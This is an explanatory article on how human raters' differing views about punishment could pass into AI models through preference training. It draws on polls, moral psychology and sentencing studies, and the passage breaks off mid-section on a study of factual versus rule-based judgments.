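# How raters' punitive attitudes shape AI judgments about wrongdoing and responsibility

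## What are punitive attitudes, and how could a rater's reach an AI model?

Punitive attitudes, or punitiveness, are a person's views on how severe the response to wrongdoing should be. Researchers measure them with survey questions, or by asking people to choose a sentence for a case described in a few lines (a vignette). Answers vary considerably between people. This variation could affect AI models because the companies that build chatbots pay people, called raters, annotators or labellers, to compare the chatbots' answers, and then train their models on the results. If raters who favour harsh treatment also favour harsh answers, and training passes that preference on, a model's advice about a thief or a cheat depends partly on who did the rating.

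Suppose a shop manager asks a model what to do about an employee who took 400 dollars from the till, and the model produces two answers. In the severe one, it advises the manager to dismiss the employee and report the theft to the police. In the lenient one, it advises a formal warning and repayment. Both answers are clear, polite and free of factual mistakes, so a rater who has to pick one needs some other basis for choosing. The rater's own view about punishment is an obvious candidate.

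### Wrongness, responsibility, blame and punishment

Two raters can agree that an employee did wrong and still choose different answers, because whether she did wrong and whether she should lose her job are separate judgments. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological research, Malle (2021) sorted moral judgments into four classes. An evaluation is just a sense that something is bad, and people form it within about half a second. A norm judgment concerns what people may or must do ("staff must not take cash from the till"), and people mostly make it before anyone has acted. A wrongness judgment is that a particular intentional act violated a norm. Blame is directed at a person and draws on the most information: whether the employee caused the loss, whether she meant to, what her reasons were and, if she did not mean to, whether she could and should have prevented it.

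Small changes to the till case show how these can differ. An employee who took the money for an urgent prescription still broke the rule, but many people would blame her less. If the till is 400 dollars short because she kept miscounting change, she committed no intentional wrong, but the manager can still blame her for carelessness.

It is less certain how cleanly people separate the four judgments in practice. Malle cites a 2012 experiment by Linke in which participants judged the theft of $1,000 worth of clothing by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Ratings of how bad the theft was varied with how close the thief was to the participant, but ratings of how morally wrong it was did not. However, O'Hara and colleagues found in 2010 that people gave very similar ratings whether the question used "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Malle suspects that this similarity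 comes from the format of such studies, which put every question on a rating scale and ask about acts already done. The evidence for treating blame separately is stronger, because in studies that compared the judgments directly, the outcome of an act affected blame more than wrongness.

"Responsibility" can mean that someone caused an outcome, had a duty, has the capacity for moral decisions, or deserves blame. Malle reports that moral psychologists have almost entirely abandoned the term because of this ambiguity. It is useful in the narrow sense, in which the employee is responsible if she caused the shortage. Blame adds the judgment that she was at fault, and punishment adds the judgment that she should suffer some consequence.

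Malle calls punishment an "almost moral judgment" and leaves it out of his four classes. Recommendations to punish depend on blame, and several studies found that the other facts of a case influence the recommended sanction through blame. But blame doesn't determine which response people choose. In economic games where a bystander sees one player treat another unfairly, between 15 and 60 percent of people punish, depending on the rules, and they do so mainly when they have no other option. If they can compensate the victim instead, they tend to do that. In one experiment, about 40 percent of people said they would later punish an unfair player, but far fewer did so when they could avoid it.

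Both findings affect what we can infer from a rater's choice. A rater who sees only "dismiss her and call the police" and "let it go" may pick the first because there is no better option, then switch once repayment is offered. Severity also has no consequences for the rater, who will never meet the employee or have to replace her, so his choice is closer to saying he would punish her than to actually punishing her.

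### What punishment is for

People who blame the employee equally may still disagree about what a response should achieve. Philosophers have studied this question mostly in criminal law. They seldom discuss punishment at work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) notes, and their conclusions may need adjusting to apply there. The entry defines legal punishment as a deliberate burden that also condemns. A parking ticket imposes a burden without condemning, so it is only a penalty. A criminal conviction and sentence for the theft would do both. Repayment alone would only return the money. Dismissal might count as punishment, depending on whether the manager means it as a rebuke or only wants to replace the employee.

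The usual list of aims has six entries, and they divide over the two answers roughly as follows.

| Aim | What it asks for | Which answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | The wrongdoer bears a burden because she deserves it | The severe one, if 400 dollars deserves that much |
| Deterrence | Fear of the consequences keeps her and others from stealing | Usually the severe one |
| Incapacitation | She loses the opportunity to do it again | Dismissal, with or without the police |
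| Rehabilitation | She changes, so that it does not recur | Usually the lenient one |
| Denunciation | The response declares that the act was wrong | The severe one most loudly, though a formal warning also counts |
| Restoration | She repairs the harm, often by agreement with the victim | The lenient one, for the repayment |

The table says "usually" because both deterrence and retribution can also give reasons for restraint. Deterrence is a consequentialist theory, and consequentialists hold that punishment is justified only if it does more good than harm, including harm to the offender's family, and nothing less burdensome would work as well. A manager who believed that a warning would stop the thefts just as well would therefore have a reason to prefer the warning. Some retributivists hold that desert is a positive reason to punish, while others treat it only as a limit, so that nobody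 should suffer more than she deserves. Someone who applied that limit strictly could reject the police report as too harsh for the theft of 400 dollars.

One objection to denunciation is that a formal statement can condemn an act without imposing any further hardship. Restoration, on the other hand, may not condemn the act enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts neighbours who feud over trifles, and might do well to drop the accusations and settle, with a violent husband, whose wife would be betrayed if his violence were called a mere "conflict". Theft from a till falls somewhere between these cases. McDermott argues that a criminal owes a moral debt as well as a material one, and that returning stolen money settles only the material debt. Raters who feel that "giving it back isn't enough" are expressing a similar view.

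Under section 718 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), a sentence may pursue one or more of six objectives: denunciation, deterrence, separation from society where necessary, rehabilitation, reparation, and a sense of responsibility in the offender. In England and Wales, section 57 of the *Sentencing Act 2020* (2020) requires courts sentencing adults to consider punishment, the reduction of crime, reform and rehabilitation, public protection, and reparation. Neither section ranks its aims. Someone who prefers a severe answer and someone who prefers a lenient one can therefore both appeal to purposes the law recognises, so a developer cannot look up in these sections which of them is mistaken.

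A rater can hold any of these aims and be more or less punitive. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the question of why a society should punish at all from the questions of whom to punish and how much. Punitiveness mostly concerns the last question. Two raters may both care about deterrence and disagree only over whether a warning is enough to deter. A retributivist with modest views about what theft deserves may be milder than a colleague who thinks only of prevention.

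### How a preference gets into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Lambert (2025) gives an example of the result in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model at this stage, supplied George W. Bush's name and then rambled about Florida's governor, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The model has absorbed a great deal, presumably including many people's opinions about thieves, but it does not yet behave like an adviser.

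In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers, so whoever writes an example about workplace theft directly sets a level of severity for the model to learn. People used to write most of these examples, but according to Lambert, stronger models now do, except on the hardest problems.

Raters are mainly involved in the next stage, preference training. They read two answers to the same question and mark which is better, often on a scale that also shows how strongly they prefer it. They may choose a flawed answer because the other seems worse. In Anthropic's early work, raters used an eight-point scale, but the training used only which answer they preferred, not how strongly. A rater who found the police report monstrous and one who thought it slightly heavy-handed would therefore have contributed the same preference.

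*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how developers use the raters' marks. If several raters have judged the same pair, developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority vote. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. This training uses a formula that turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that raters would prefer one to the other. Finally, developers adjust the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for changing it too much. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs.

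A single rater's choice can affect other cases through the reward model, which scores answers to questions that no rater saw. If raters consistently preferred the severe answer in cases like the till, the reward model might learn to favour severity in general, including in cases about a nurse who took medicine or a student who copied an essay. It might also learn to favour something else from the same labels, such as decisive advice or shorter answers.

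Developers make several decisions that could each weaken the effect of raters' personal punitiveness. Coyne lists whom to hire, how to word the task, whether to check raters against answers the developers have already marked, and whether to drop raters who give too many unexpected responses. A developer who had marked the lenient answer as correct would screen out punitive raters, perhaps without noticing. The companies that buy ratings also issue long instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. Lambert considers it still an open question whether professional raters follow these instructions or "their innate values".

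### Written rules and AI feedback

Models can now do much of the comparing. Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. The best-known early method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. A model also uses a principle to pick the better of two answers, and these choices replace raters' labels. This reduces the need for human labelling, but the resulting behaviour depends on the quality of the principles, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out.

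Written rules have since become more central to training. Anthropic uses a constitution at various stages of training its Claude models, and Claude also uses it to write training data, including rankings of possible responses. In alignment experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic combined training on documents consistent with the constitution, example answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied settings. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and has trained reasoning models to refer to its written safety policies. Rules can also guide human raters. In 2022, Glaese and colleagues used written principles to make raters' judgments more accurate. Developers can also give a grading model a rubric, which is a checklist for each question.

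None of this resolves the disagreement about the till. If a rubric includes the line "recommends a proportionate response", the grading model still has to decide whether a police report over 400 dollars is proportionate, and its inclination will come from its training, which may include earlier human ratings. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but low in bias, while AI feedback is consistent but high in bias. A hundred raters would split between the two answers, but a single grading model might favor the same one every time.

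Lambert reports that companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that nobody outside them knows how they balance human and AI feedback. Raters' attitudes could therefore strongly influence one company's newest model and have very little effect on another's.

### Four links

Four things have to be true for a rater's punitiveness to affect the advice the manager sees. No known study follows the whole path from raters' measured attitudes to a trained model's advice on punishment, so the evidence for each step has to be considered separately.

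1. People differ in how severely they would treat the same wrongdoing. If nearly everyone would give the employee a warning, the choice of raters hardly matters.
2. The difference shows in the labels. It may not, if raters set their own views aside and follow instructions, or choose between the answers on clarity and tone.
3. Training transmits the difference. A majority vote can erase a punitive minority before the reward model sees it, and AI feedback can swamp what is left.
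4. The model's advice changes. Even a reward model that favours severity may fail to move the final answer, because the penalty for straying holds the model back or a written rule points the other way.

A harsh answer to the manager would not by itself show that raters' attitudes had shaped the model, since the text the model first learned from, the example answers and the developers' rules could each produce one. A better test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained on the choices of punitive raters and the other on those of lenient raters, with everything else held fixed.

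## Who wants wrongdoing punished more harshly?

In the United States, Republicans favour harsher punishment than Democrats on most poll questions about crime, and the gap between the parties is wider than the gaps by race, age or education. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults from July 2026. Gallup's *Americans Prefer Tempered Crime-Fighting Methods* (2025) covers a wider set of policies, using an October 2025 poll. Gallup's *Americans More Critical of U.S. Criminal Justice System* gives figures from 2020 and 2023 on whether Americans think the system is tough enough.

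| Percentage who agree | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the death penalty for murder (Oliphant and Cerda, July 2026) | 66 | 84 | 51 |
| Favour the death penalty for murder (Gallup, October 2025) | 52 | 81 | 32 |
| Treat violent offenders aged 14 to 17 as adults (Gallup, October 2025) | 41 | 65 | 27 |
| Put more resources into law enforcement than into social problems (Gallup, October 2025) | 29 | 63 | 8 |
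| The justice system is not tough enough (Gallup, October 2023) | 58 | 75 | 42 |

The first two rows are not directly comparable, because Pew has found more support for the death penalty online than by telephone. Both still show a wide gap between the parties.

Party is still a poor predictor of a person's views on punishment. A Republican and a Democrat picked at random from Pew's respondents would give the same answer about the death penalty roughly half the time. Democrats also disagree with each other, with 62 percent of conservative and moderate Democrats in favour of the death penalty, compared with 38 percent of liberal ones. The parties agree on some harsh measures. In Gallup's poll, 71 to 77 percent of each partisan group wanted a law that holds parents responsible when their children commit crimes with the parents' guns.

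Support for the death penalty also varies with education, mainly among Democrats. Oliphant and Cerda report that 71 percent of people with a high school education or less favour it, compared with 52 percent of people with a postgraduate degree. Among Democrats, the figures are 60 and 36 percent, while Republicans' views hardly vary with education. Hiring mainly graduates as raters would therefore probably produce a milder group if they were Democrats, but would make little difference if they were Republicans.

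Pew found that 70 percent of White adults support the death penalty, compared with 65 percent of Asian adults (English speakers only), 62 percent of Hispanic adults and 49 percent of Black adults. Support is 59 percent among people under 30 and between 66 and 70 percent in the older groups. *The Death Penalty in 2025* (Death Penalty Information Center, 2025) cites Gallup data with a stronger age pattern. Support was 41 percent among people aged 18 to 34 and 46 percent among those aged 35 to 54, so it must be well above half among people over 54. Gallup also reports that men support strict policies more than women do, but gives no figures.

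These attitudes can change quickly. The share of Americans who told Gallup the justice system was not tough enough rose from 41 percent in 2020, the lowest Gallup had recorded, to 58 percent in 2023. This 17-point rise is larger than the 14-point gap in 2023 between White adults (63 percent) and people of colour (49 percent), so when a company recruits its raters could matter as much as their race. Support for treating violent teenagers as adults, by contrast, fell from 65 percent in 2000 to 41 percent in 2025, mainly because Democrats and independents changed their minds.

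### Crime, moral decline and race

In *The social sources of Americans' punitiveness* (2010), Unnever and Cullen compared three of the reasons criminologists have proposed for why some people are more punitive than others. They used interviews with 1,620 Americans from the 2000 National Election Survey, according to Pacific Standard's *‘Toughness’ on Crime Linked to Racial Resentment*.

The first explanation is that people believe crime is rising and no longer trust the police and courts to protect them, so they support severe sentences. The second is that people see crime as a sign that society is losing its shared morals and want punishment to reaffirm them. The third is racial animus: many Americans picture criminals as Black, and those who resent Black people want criminals treated harshly.

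Each explanation received some support, but racial animus had the most consistent effect. People who thought crime was getting worse were more punitive, whereas distrust of the courts made no clear difference. Worry about moral decline predicted a general preference for punishment over social remedies, but it stopped predicting support for the death penalty once the analysis controlled for the other explanations.

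*Twenty-First Century Punitiveness* (2017) repeated the test with another national survey, the General Social Survey, using data from 2000 and 2014. The two questions were whether respondents favoured the death penalty for murder and whether they thought their local courts were too harsh, about right or not harsh enough. The paper also added a fourth explanation, hostility towards the poor, which it measured by opposition to welfare and to government action against poverty. Racial resentment and hostility towards the poor predicted harsher answers to both questions in both years, even after controls for political orientation, religiosity, education, age, sex and race. Social anxiety, the belief that other people are selfish and can't be trusted, replaced moral decline in this analysis and also predicted both answers in 2014.

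The measure of "racial resentment" is harder to interpret. Respondents scored high if they opposed hiring preferences for Black people, thought the government spent too much on helping them, and agreed that Black people should work their way up without special favours. Someone who dislikes government help for anybody would give many of the same answers. The controls for political orientation and attitudes to welfare deal with part of this problem, but probably not all of it. Cruder prejudice (rating Black people as lazy or unintelligent) had no direct link to punitiveness in the combined analysis, but in some tests it had an indirect link through racial resentment.

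*The Sources of Support for Public Punitiveness* summarises research on "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on repeat offenders. Worries about family life and a lack of shared values predicted support for these laws, while concern about the risk of crime had almost no effect. Butler (2020) found that racial beliefs were associated with thirteen opinions about punishment and rehabilitation, even though punitiveness was declining overall.

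All of these results are correlations. But if resentment does cause harshness, a rater's choice in the till case may depend on how he pictures the employee. The manager doesn't mention her race or income, so the rater can imagine both.

### Ideology and beliefs about why people offend

Political ideology is one of the strongest predictors of punitiveness. In the last study in *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025), 300 Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, rated their politics on a nine-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. They also rated their support for eight policies, such as longer sentences for all crimes and locking up more young offenders. People one standard deviation more conservative than average tended to support these policies about half a standard deviation more than average (standardised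 coefficient .53). Ideology accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in support (.53 squared), which is a lot for a single question but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Anderson and colleagues tested whether "slippery slope" thinking explains the connection between conservatism and harsher sentencing. A manager who thinks this way expects 400 dollars today to become 4,000 next month, which is a reason to act severely now. Conservatives found slippery slope arguments more logical, and people who found them logical wanted harsher sentences. But the path from ideology through slippery slope thinking to sentencing had a coefficient of only .03, so it explains very little of the .53 connection.

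Beliefs about what causes crime may explain more. Thompson and Bobo (2011), in *Thinking about Crime*, analysed a 2001 survey of nearly 1,000 White and 1,000 Black Americans, who said whether they agreed with four explanations of why people become criminals. Two explanations were individual (criminals are lazy, or they don't care about other people's rights) and two were social (poverty, or the lack of guaranteed work). Most respondents accepted explanations of both kinds, but 52 percent of White respondents leaned towards individual explanations and 15 percent towards social ones, compared with 29 and 33 percent of Black respondents.

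The respondents also chose whether to spend money on police and prisons or on education and job training. Those who blamed individuals had about three times the odds of choosing police and prisons as those who blamed social conditions, after controls for race, ideology and several other factors. Yet these beliefs explained only about 16 percent of the difference between Black and White respondents on that choice. Thompson and Bobo suggest that distrust of the justice system also contributes to the difference. Black Americans are much more likely to have a friend or relative in prison, even when they have a degree and a good income.

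Sex differences are more complicated in the same survey than in Gallup's, because which sex is more punitive depends on the question. Women were less likely than men to choose police and prisons over education, but more likely to want stricter parole boards. Recent victims of crime were not significantly harsher than other people on the spending question, but they made up only about 6 percent of respondents, so the survey could easily have missed a difference.

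The evidence on religion is weaker. Earlier research found religious people more punitive, but in Thompson and Bobo's analysis, church attendance was not significantly related to views on spending or parole. Churchgoing may have opposite effects in different congregations, since some stress personal responsibility while the Black Protestant tradition also stresses community. Attendance is also a poor measure of what a person believes about sin or forgiveness.

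### Free will, and three European countries

Someone who thinks the employee could have chosen not to steal has a reason to blame her, which someone who attributes the theft to her upbringing and debts may lack. In *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment*, Solum, Stephenson and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who believe more strongly in free will favour harsher sentences, and whether these beliefs and sentencing preferences differ between countries. They surveyed 98 Norwegians, 115 Swedes and 115 Britons, mostly through Prolific. Norway and Sweden have traditionally emphasised rehabilitation, while the British system gives more weight to deserved punishment. England and Wales also allow life sentences, which Norway does not.

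Norwegian, Swedish and British participants read about a healthcare worker who murdered an elderly man in his care after an argument over a card game, and rated from 1 to 7 how severely the worker should be punished. Norwegians gave the mildest ratings, followed by Swedes and then Britons. The odds of a harsher rating were about 1.9 times as high for Britons as for Norwegians. Norwegians also attached more importance than Britons to treating offenders and understanding why they had offended, but Swedes did not, despite their country's traditions. Solum and colleagues suggest that recent worry about gangs and guns may have made Swedes more punitive.

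Stronger belief in free will predicted harsher ratings, and stronger belief that prior causes determine behaviour predicted milder ones. The effects were modest. The average British score on the free will scale was about 24, and a difference of ten points corresponded to 0.4 points of severity. Beliefs about free will, determinism and the soul together explained about 9 percent of the variation.

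In a follow-up question, the murderer had completed a rehabilitation programme that was 100 percent effective. Respondents could release him at once, release him with a fine, give him half the sentence or impose the maximum. Further punishment could still deter others, but it could not protect anyone from him, so a preference for the maximum here is probably closer to pure retribution than the first rating is. Believers in free will were again more likely to choose the maximum, but the three nationalities did not differ significantly.

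A hundred or so paid volunteers can't represent a country, and the groups also differed in education and gender balance. The study is better evidence that beliefs and severity are linked than that Britons in general are harsher than Norwegians. Evidence from other countries is limited. Anderson and colleagues found that conservatives in the Netherlands, Finland and Chile were also more inclined to slippery slope thinking, but they measured support for harsh sentencing only in the United States.

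### Agreement about which crimes are worse

People who disagree about how much to punish usually agree about which of two common crimes is worse. In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, Robinson and Kurzban asked participants to rank the wrongdoers in 24 short scenarios by how much punishment each deserved. The scenarios included theft, assault, robbery, rape and several kinds of killing, some with complications such as self-defence or insanity, according to Orin Kerr's review for Jotwell.

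The rankings were almost identical. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) reports a Kendall's W of 0.95 for this task. W is 1 when everyone gives the same order and 0 when there is no agreement. In a large group, it is close to the average rank correlation between two members. People judging the brightness of groups of spots also reached 0.95, while travel magazine readers ranking eight destinations reached 0.52 and economists ranking the top twenty journals in their field reached 0.095.

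Jones and colleagues separate two decisions that debates about punishment often treat as one. A society first decides how to punish its worst offenders, whether by execution, life in prison or fifteen years. It then places every other offender below them. People can disagree strongly about the harshest punishment and still rank the cases in the same order. *Disagreements about Justice* (2013) makes the same point about individuals. Some people are harsher overall and others more lenient, which obscures how much they agree about who is more to blame.

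A second experiment by Robinson and Kurzban used twelve scenarios about publicly disputed conduct, including drunk driving, drug offences, prostitution and late abortion. This time, people's rankings differed widely.

In *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism*, Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) argue against the idea of a shared sense of justice, which they say ignores research showing deep disagreement about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. Labels such as "theft" and "violence" hide much of this disagreement, because people with different values dispute whether a given act was justified. Their examples include disputes over self-defence and a traveller who steals a bus ticket from a wealthy passenger to avoid missing a best friend's wedding.

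In their reply, *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010) say they never claimed that people agree about every theft. They built their 24 scenarios only from principles they already believed nearly everyone accepted, such as that hurting a person is worse than damaging property and that harming someone on purpose is worse than doing so carelessly. They expect people to agree about a man who steals a clock radio from a car, but not about one who steals the ashes of the owner's father, because people value ashes so differently.

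This reply answers the charge of overclaiming, but it also limits what we can conclude from the 0.95. The experiment shows that people apply widely shared principles consistently, even across 24 cases at once, but not how many real cases depend on those principles alone. The plain till theft is probably a case people agree on, but it may not be if the employee took the money because the manager had withheld her wages.

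### Agreement on outrage, disagreement on dollars

American juries have a similar problem with punitive damages, the money a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensating the victim. *Punitive Damages*, a book on how juries reach these awards, describes two identical cases against BMW in Alabama, tried before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

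In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. Participants rated how outrageous the conduct was and how severely it deserved punishment on a scale from 0 to 6. These ratings were fairly uniform across race, age, education, wealth and gender, but the dollar awards were erratic. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) note that judgments are often erratic when a scale has no upper limit. Two jurors who both rate a company's conduct 4 out of 6 can award very different sums.

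The researchers also simulated juries by drawing random groups of twelve respondents and taking each group's average or median judgment as its verdict. *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* reports that all-white, all-poor, all-female or all-old juries would probably rank a set of cases very similarly.

That can be true even though groups differ by 20 or 30 points in the polls. The polls ask about fixed penalties, such as execution or trial as an adult, so they pick up differences in what people count as severe punishment. A rating of "5 out of 6" can hide those differences, because each respondent decides what a 5 involves. The polls also ask about murderers and violent teenagers, who are more politically charged subjects than a company that injures a customer.

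### What a comparison of two answers records

A rater in preference training compares two possible responses to one wrongdoer rather than ranking wrongdoers, so his choice depends mainly on how severe a response he thinks the case calls for. Agreement about which crimes are worse does little to settle that choice.

As a simple model, suppose that responses run from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (the harshest penalty available), and that a rater picks whichever answer is closer to the severity he considers right. In the invented numbers below, the harsh rater always wants two points more than the mild one.

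| Case | Mild rater wants | Harsh rater wants | Answers offered | Mild rater picks | Harsh rater picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee eats a sandwich from the stockroom | 1 | 3 | 0 or 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Employee takes 400 dollars from the till | 3 | 5 | 2 or 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Stranger robs the shop with a gun | 7 | 9 | 2 or 8 | 8 | 8 |

The two raters rank the cases in the same order, so Kendall's W for them would be 1, the maximum, but they give opposite labels in two of the three cases. Each label depends only on whether the rater's preferred severity is above or below the midpoint between the two answers. The raters agree about the robbery because the midpoint is 5 and both prefer a severity above that.

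How much of the raters' disagreement a developer sees therefore depends on which answers the model produced. If both answers about the till had been severe, say 6 and 8, both raters would have picked the 6 and appeared to agree. The mild rater's label would also have favoured a response twice as severe as the one he wanted.

Comparisons spare raters the trouble juries have in setting a dollar amount, but they don't show how severe a punishment a rater would have chosen.

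We can use the coefficient of .53 to estimate how much the choice of raters might matter. We assume that attitudes are normally distributed, that general support for harsh sentencing carries over fully to the till case, and that a rater of average punitiveness would be undecided between the two answers. Then about 73 percent of raters one standard deviation more conservative than average would pick the severe answer, compared with about 27 percent of those one standard deviation more liberal. The real difference is probably smaller, because the policies in that study concerned crime and prisons, and someone who wants longer sentences for burglars may still give a shop worker a second chance.

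Raters may disagree even about which wrongdoer is worse when the conduct is disputed, as with drugs and drunk driving. A rater who is harsher than another about theft may be more lenient about drugs, so a single punitiveness score would predict that rater's labels badly.

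## How much does the way a question is asked change how harsh the answer is?

In October 2026, Gallup found 49 percent of Americans in favour of the death penalty for murder, its first reading below half since 1971, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion About Death Penalty*. Three months earlier, Pew had found 66 percent in favour. The 17-point gap is almost as wide as the one Pew found between Americans who stopped at high school and those with a postgraduate degree. Both pollsters were measuring the same population, so much of the difference must come from how they asked.

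### Why the two polls disagree

Timing explains little, because Pew's online results have stayed between 60 and 66 percent since 2019 and Gallup's figure fell by only three points between October 2025 and October 2026.

Gallup asks whether people are "in favor of the death penalty for a person convicted of murder", and Pew's wording is almost the same. The Rose Institute at Claremont McKenna College describes both questions as very generic, but notes that Pew offers more possible answers. That may matter a little, because 36 percent of Pew's respondents chose "somewhat favor", and some of them might have said no to a yes-or-no question.

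The survey method matters most. Pew now surveys people online, while Gallup's long-running series uses telephone interviews. While Pew was switching from telephone to online surveys, it ran both at almost the same time on three occasions, and Oliphant and Cerda report the results.

| Percentage in favour | All, phone | All, online | Democrats, phone | Democrats, online | Republicans, phone | Republicans, online |
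|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 55 | 65 | 36 | 49 | 78 | 84 |
| January 2020 | 53 | 62 | 34 | 46 | 75 | 80 |
| August 2020 | 52 | 65 | 32 | 49 | 74 | 83 |

Support was 9 to 13 points higher online than by telephone. If the same difference held in 2026, a Pew telephone poll would have found 53 to 57 percent in favour, leaving only 4 to 8 points for timing, wording and sampling error to explain. Opposition was also 6 to 10 points lower online, so undecided people can't account for the difference. The gap between the parties was about 42 points by telephone and 34 online.

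Oliphant and Cerda don't say why the method matters. People may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they want someone executed. If that is the reason, raters will resemble the online respondents and answer more harshly than they would aloud, because they usually click on an answer with nobody listening.

### General views and particular choices

The same people can look harsh or mild depending on whether a pollster asks what murderers deserve or what executions achieve. In Pew's July survey, 68 percent said the death penalty was morally justified for a crime like murder, but only 39 percent said it deterred serious crime.

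In the October 2023 Gallup poll, 58 percent said the justice system was not tough enough. In the same poll, 64 percent wanted more money and effort to go to problems such as addiction and homelessness, and 35 percent wanted it to go to law enforcement. At least 22 percent must have both called the system not tough enough and favored spending on social problems (58 plus 64, minus 100). They may see no conflict, since someone can think courts are too lenient with burglars and also that treating addiction would prevent more burglaries.

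In a third question in that poll, respondents chose between stronger law enforcement and reducing bias in the justice system, and 55 percent chose enforcement. The change of alternative probably explains some of the 20-point rise, but it may not explain all of it, because one question is about money and the other is about priorities. Raters in preference training also always judge an answer against an alternative.

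### Adding facts about the offender

Poll questions about "a person convicted of murder" leave the respondent to imagine the murderer. Albrecht and Nadler (2022), in *Assigning Punishment*, tested what happens when a description supplies some details. They wrote three versions of a newspaper story about a driver who caused a fatal crash, and showed one version to each of 191 online workers in Minnesota. The first gave only the basic facts. The second added that the driver had been drinking and had a history of drunk driving. The third left out the alcohol and said he had entered the country illegally as a minor and was due to be deported. Participants then used a slider to choose a prison sentence from 0 to 10 years.

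| Version | Average sentence (years) | Standard deviation | Predicted difference between the most conservative and most liberal (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 5.37 | 3.47 | 0.3 |
| Drunk driving | 9.19 | 1.52 | 1.2 |
| Unlawful immigration | 7.54 | 3.06 | 3.2 |

Drunk driving bears directly on how much the driver is to blame, and it raised the sentence by almost four years. Participants also agreed more on the sentence when the driver was drunk, although this may be partly because the slider stopped at ten years. The driver's immigration status has nothing to do with how he drove, but it added about two years on average. Political views made a statistically significant difference only in the immigrant version, where the most conservative participants treated the immigrant about as harshly as the drunk driver.

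A bare description seems to have produced strong disagreement that had little to do with politics, perhaps because each reader imagined a different crash. The standard deviation was 3.47, and it would have been about 2.9 if people had picked numbers between 0 and 10 at random, so many of them must have chosen sentences near the ends of the scale. This is evidence against Albrecht and Nadler's interpretation of the 5.37, which is that people settle for the middle of the scale when they know very little.

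Whether a rater's politics affect their labels may therefore depend on what the prompt mentions. A developer who tested conservative and liberal raters only on bare descriptions could conclude that politics didn't matter, and then deploy the model to users who give many details about the people they complain about.

### Adding evidence about deterrence

Rose, Kuiper and colleagues (2024), in *Can criminology sway the public?*, varied what people knew about punishment, not the description of the offender. They asked 330 American adults to imagine being policymakers who faced a wave of burglaries, armed robberies or homicides and had no money for more police but could double prison sentences. Half first read a short research summary, which said that there is no conclusive evidence that harsher sentences deter crime, and that the certainty of punishment matters more. Everyone then rated their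 agreement with doubling sentences from 1 to 7.

| Crime | Without the summary | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 4.67 | 2.66 |
| Armed robbery | 5.01 | 3.15 |
| Homicide | 4.88 | 3.37 |

The summary moved the average from the harsh side of the scale to the mild side for all three crimes. About two thirds of the effect came from weakening participants' belief that doubling sentences would work. The type of crime made no significant difference, though participants rated homicide as much more serious than burglary.

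After reading the summary, participants also answered five general questions about how punitive they were, and the groups' average answers did not differ significantly. The summary seems to have changed what people chose without changing their general attitude. That attitude still predicted their choices, with a Kendall's tau of 0.44. This means, roughly, that in a random pair of participants, the more punitive one would have given the harsher answer about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two measures were unrelated.

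The wording of the main question probably exaggerates the effect of the research summary. Participants said whether they would double sentences "to effectively prevent" the crime, so anyone who accepted the research almost had to disagree. Someone who wanted burglars to serve longer because they deserve it could not say so. Evidence about deterrence has also had less consistent effects on support for the death penalty, which many people defend on moral grounds. Rose and colleagues cite two American studies in which such evidence reduced support, another in which it pushed supporters and opponents further apart, and a recent Japanese study that found no effect.

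### Asking about facts or asking about a rule

The studies described so far changed what people knew about a case or which question about punishment they answered. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) kept the case and the rule the same and changed only whether people judged the rule itself or the facts it depends on. They invented four simple codes of conduct, each prohibiting three features.

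| Code | An item breaks the rule if it has any of these | How many more violations the factual questions implied, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
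| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments and recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One group answered three factual questions about each item, such as whether the dog was large, without knowing that there was a rule. The researchers counted a yes to any of the three as a violation. A second group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group judged every item, which gave 40,000 judgments per group for each code.

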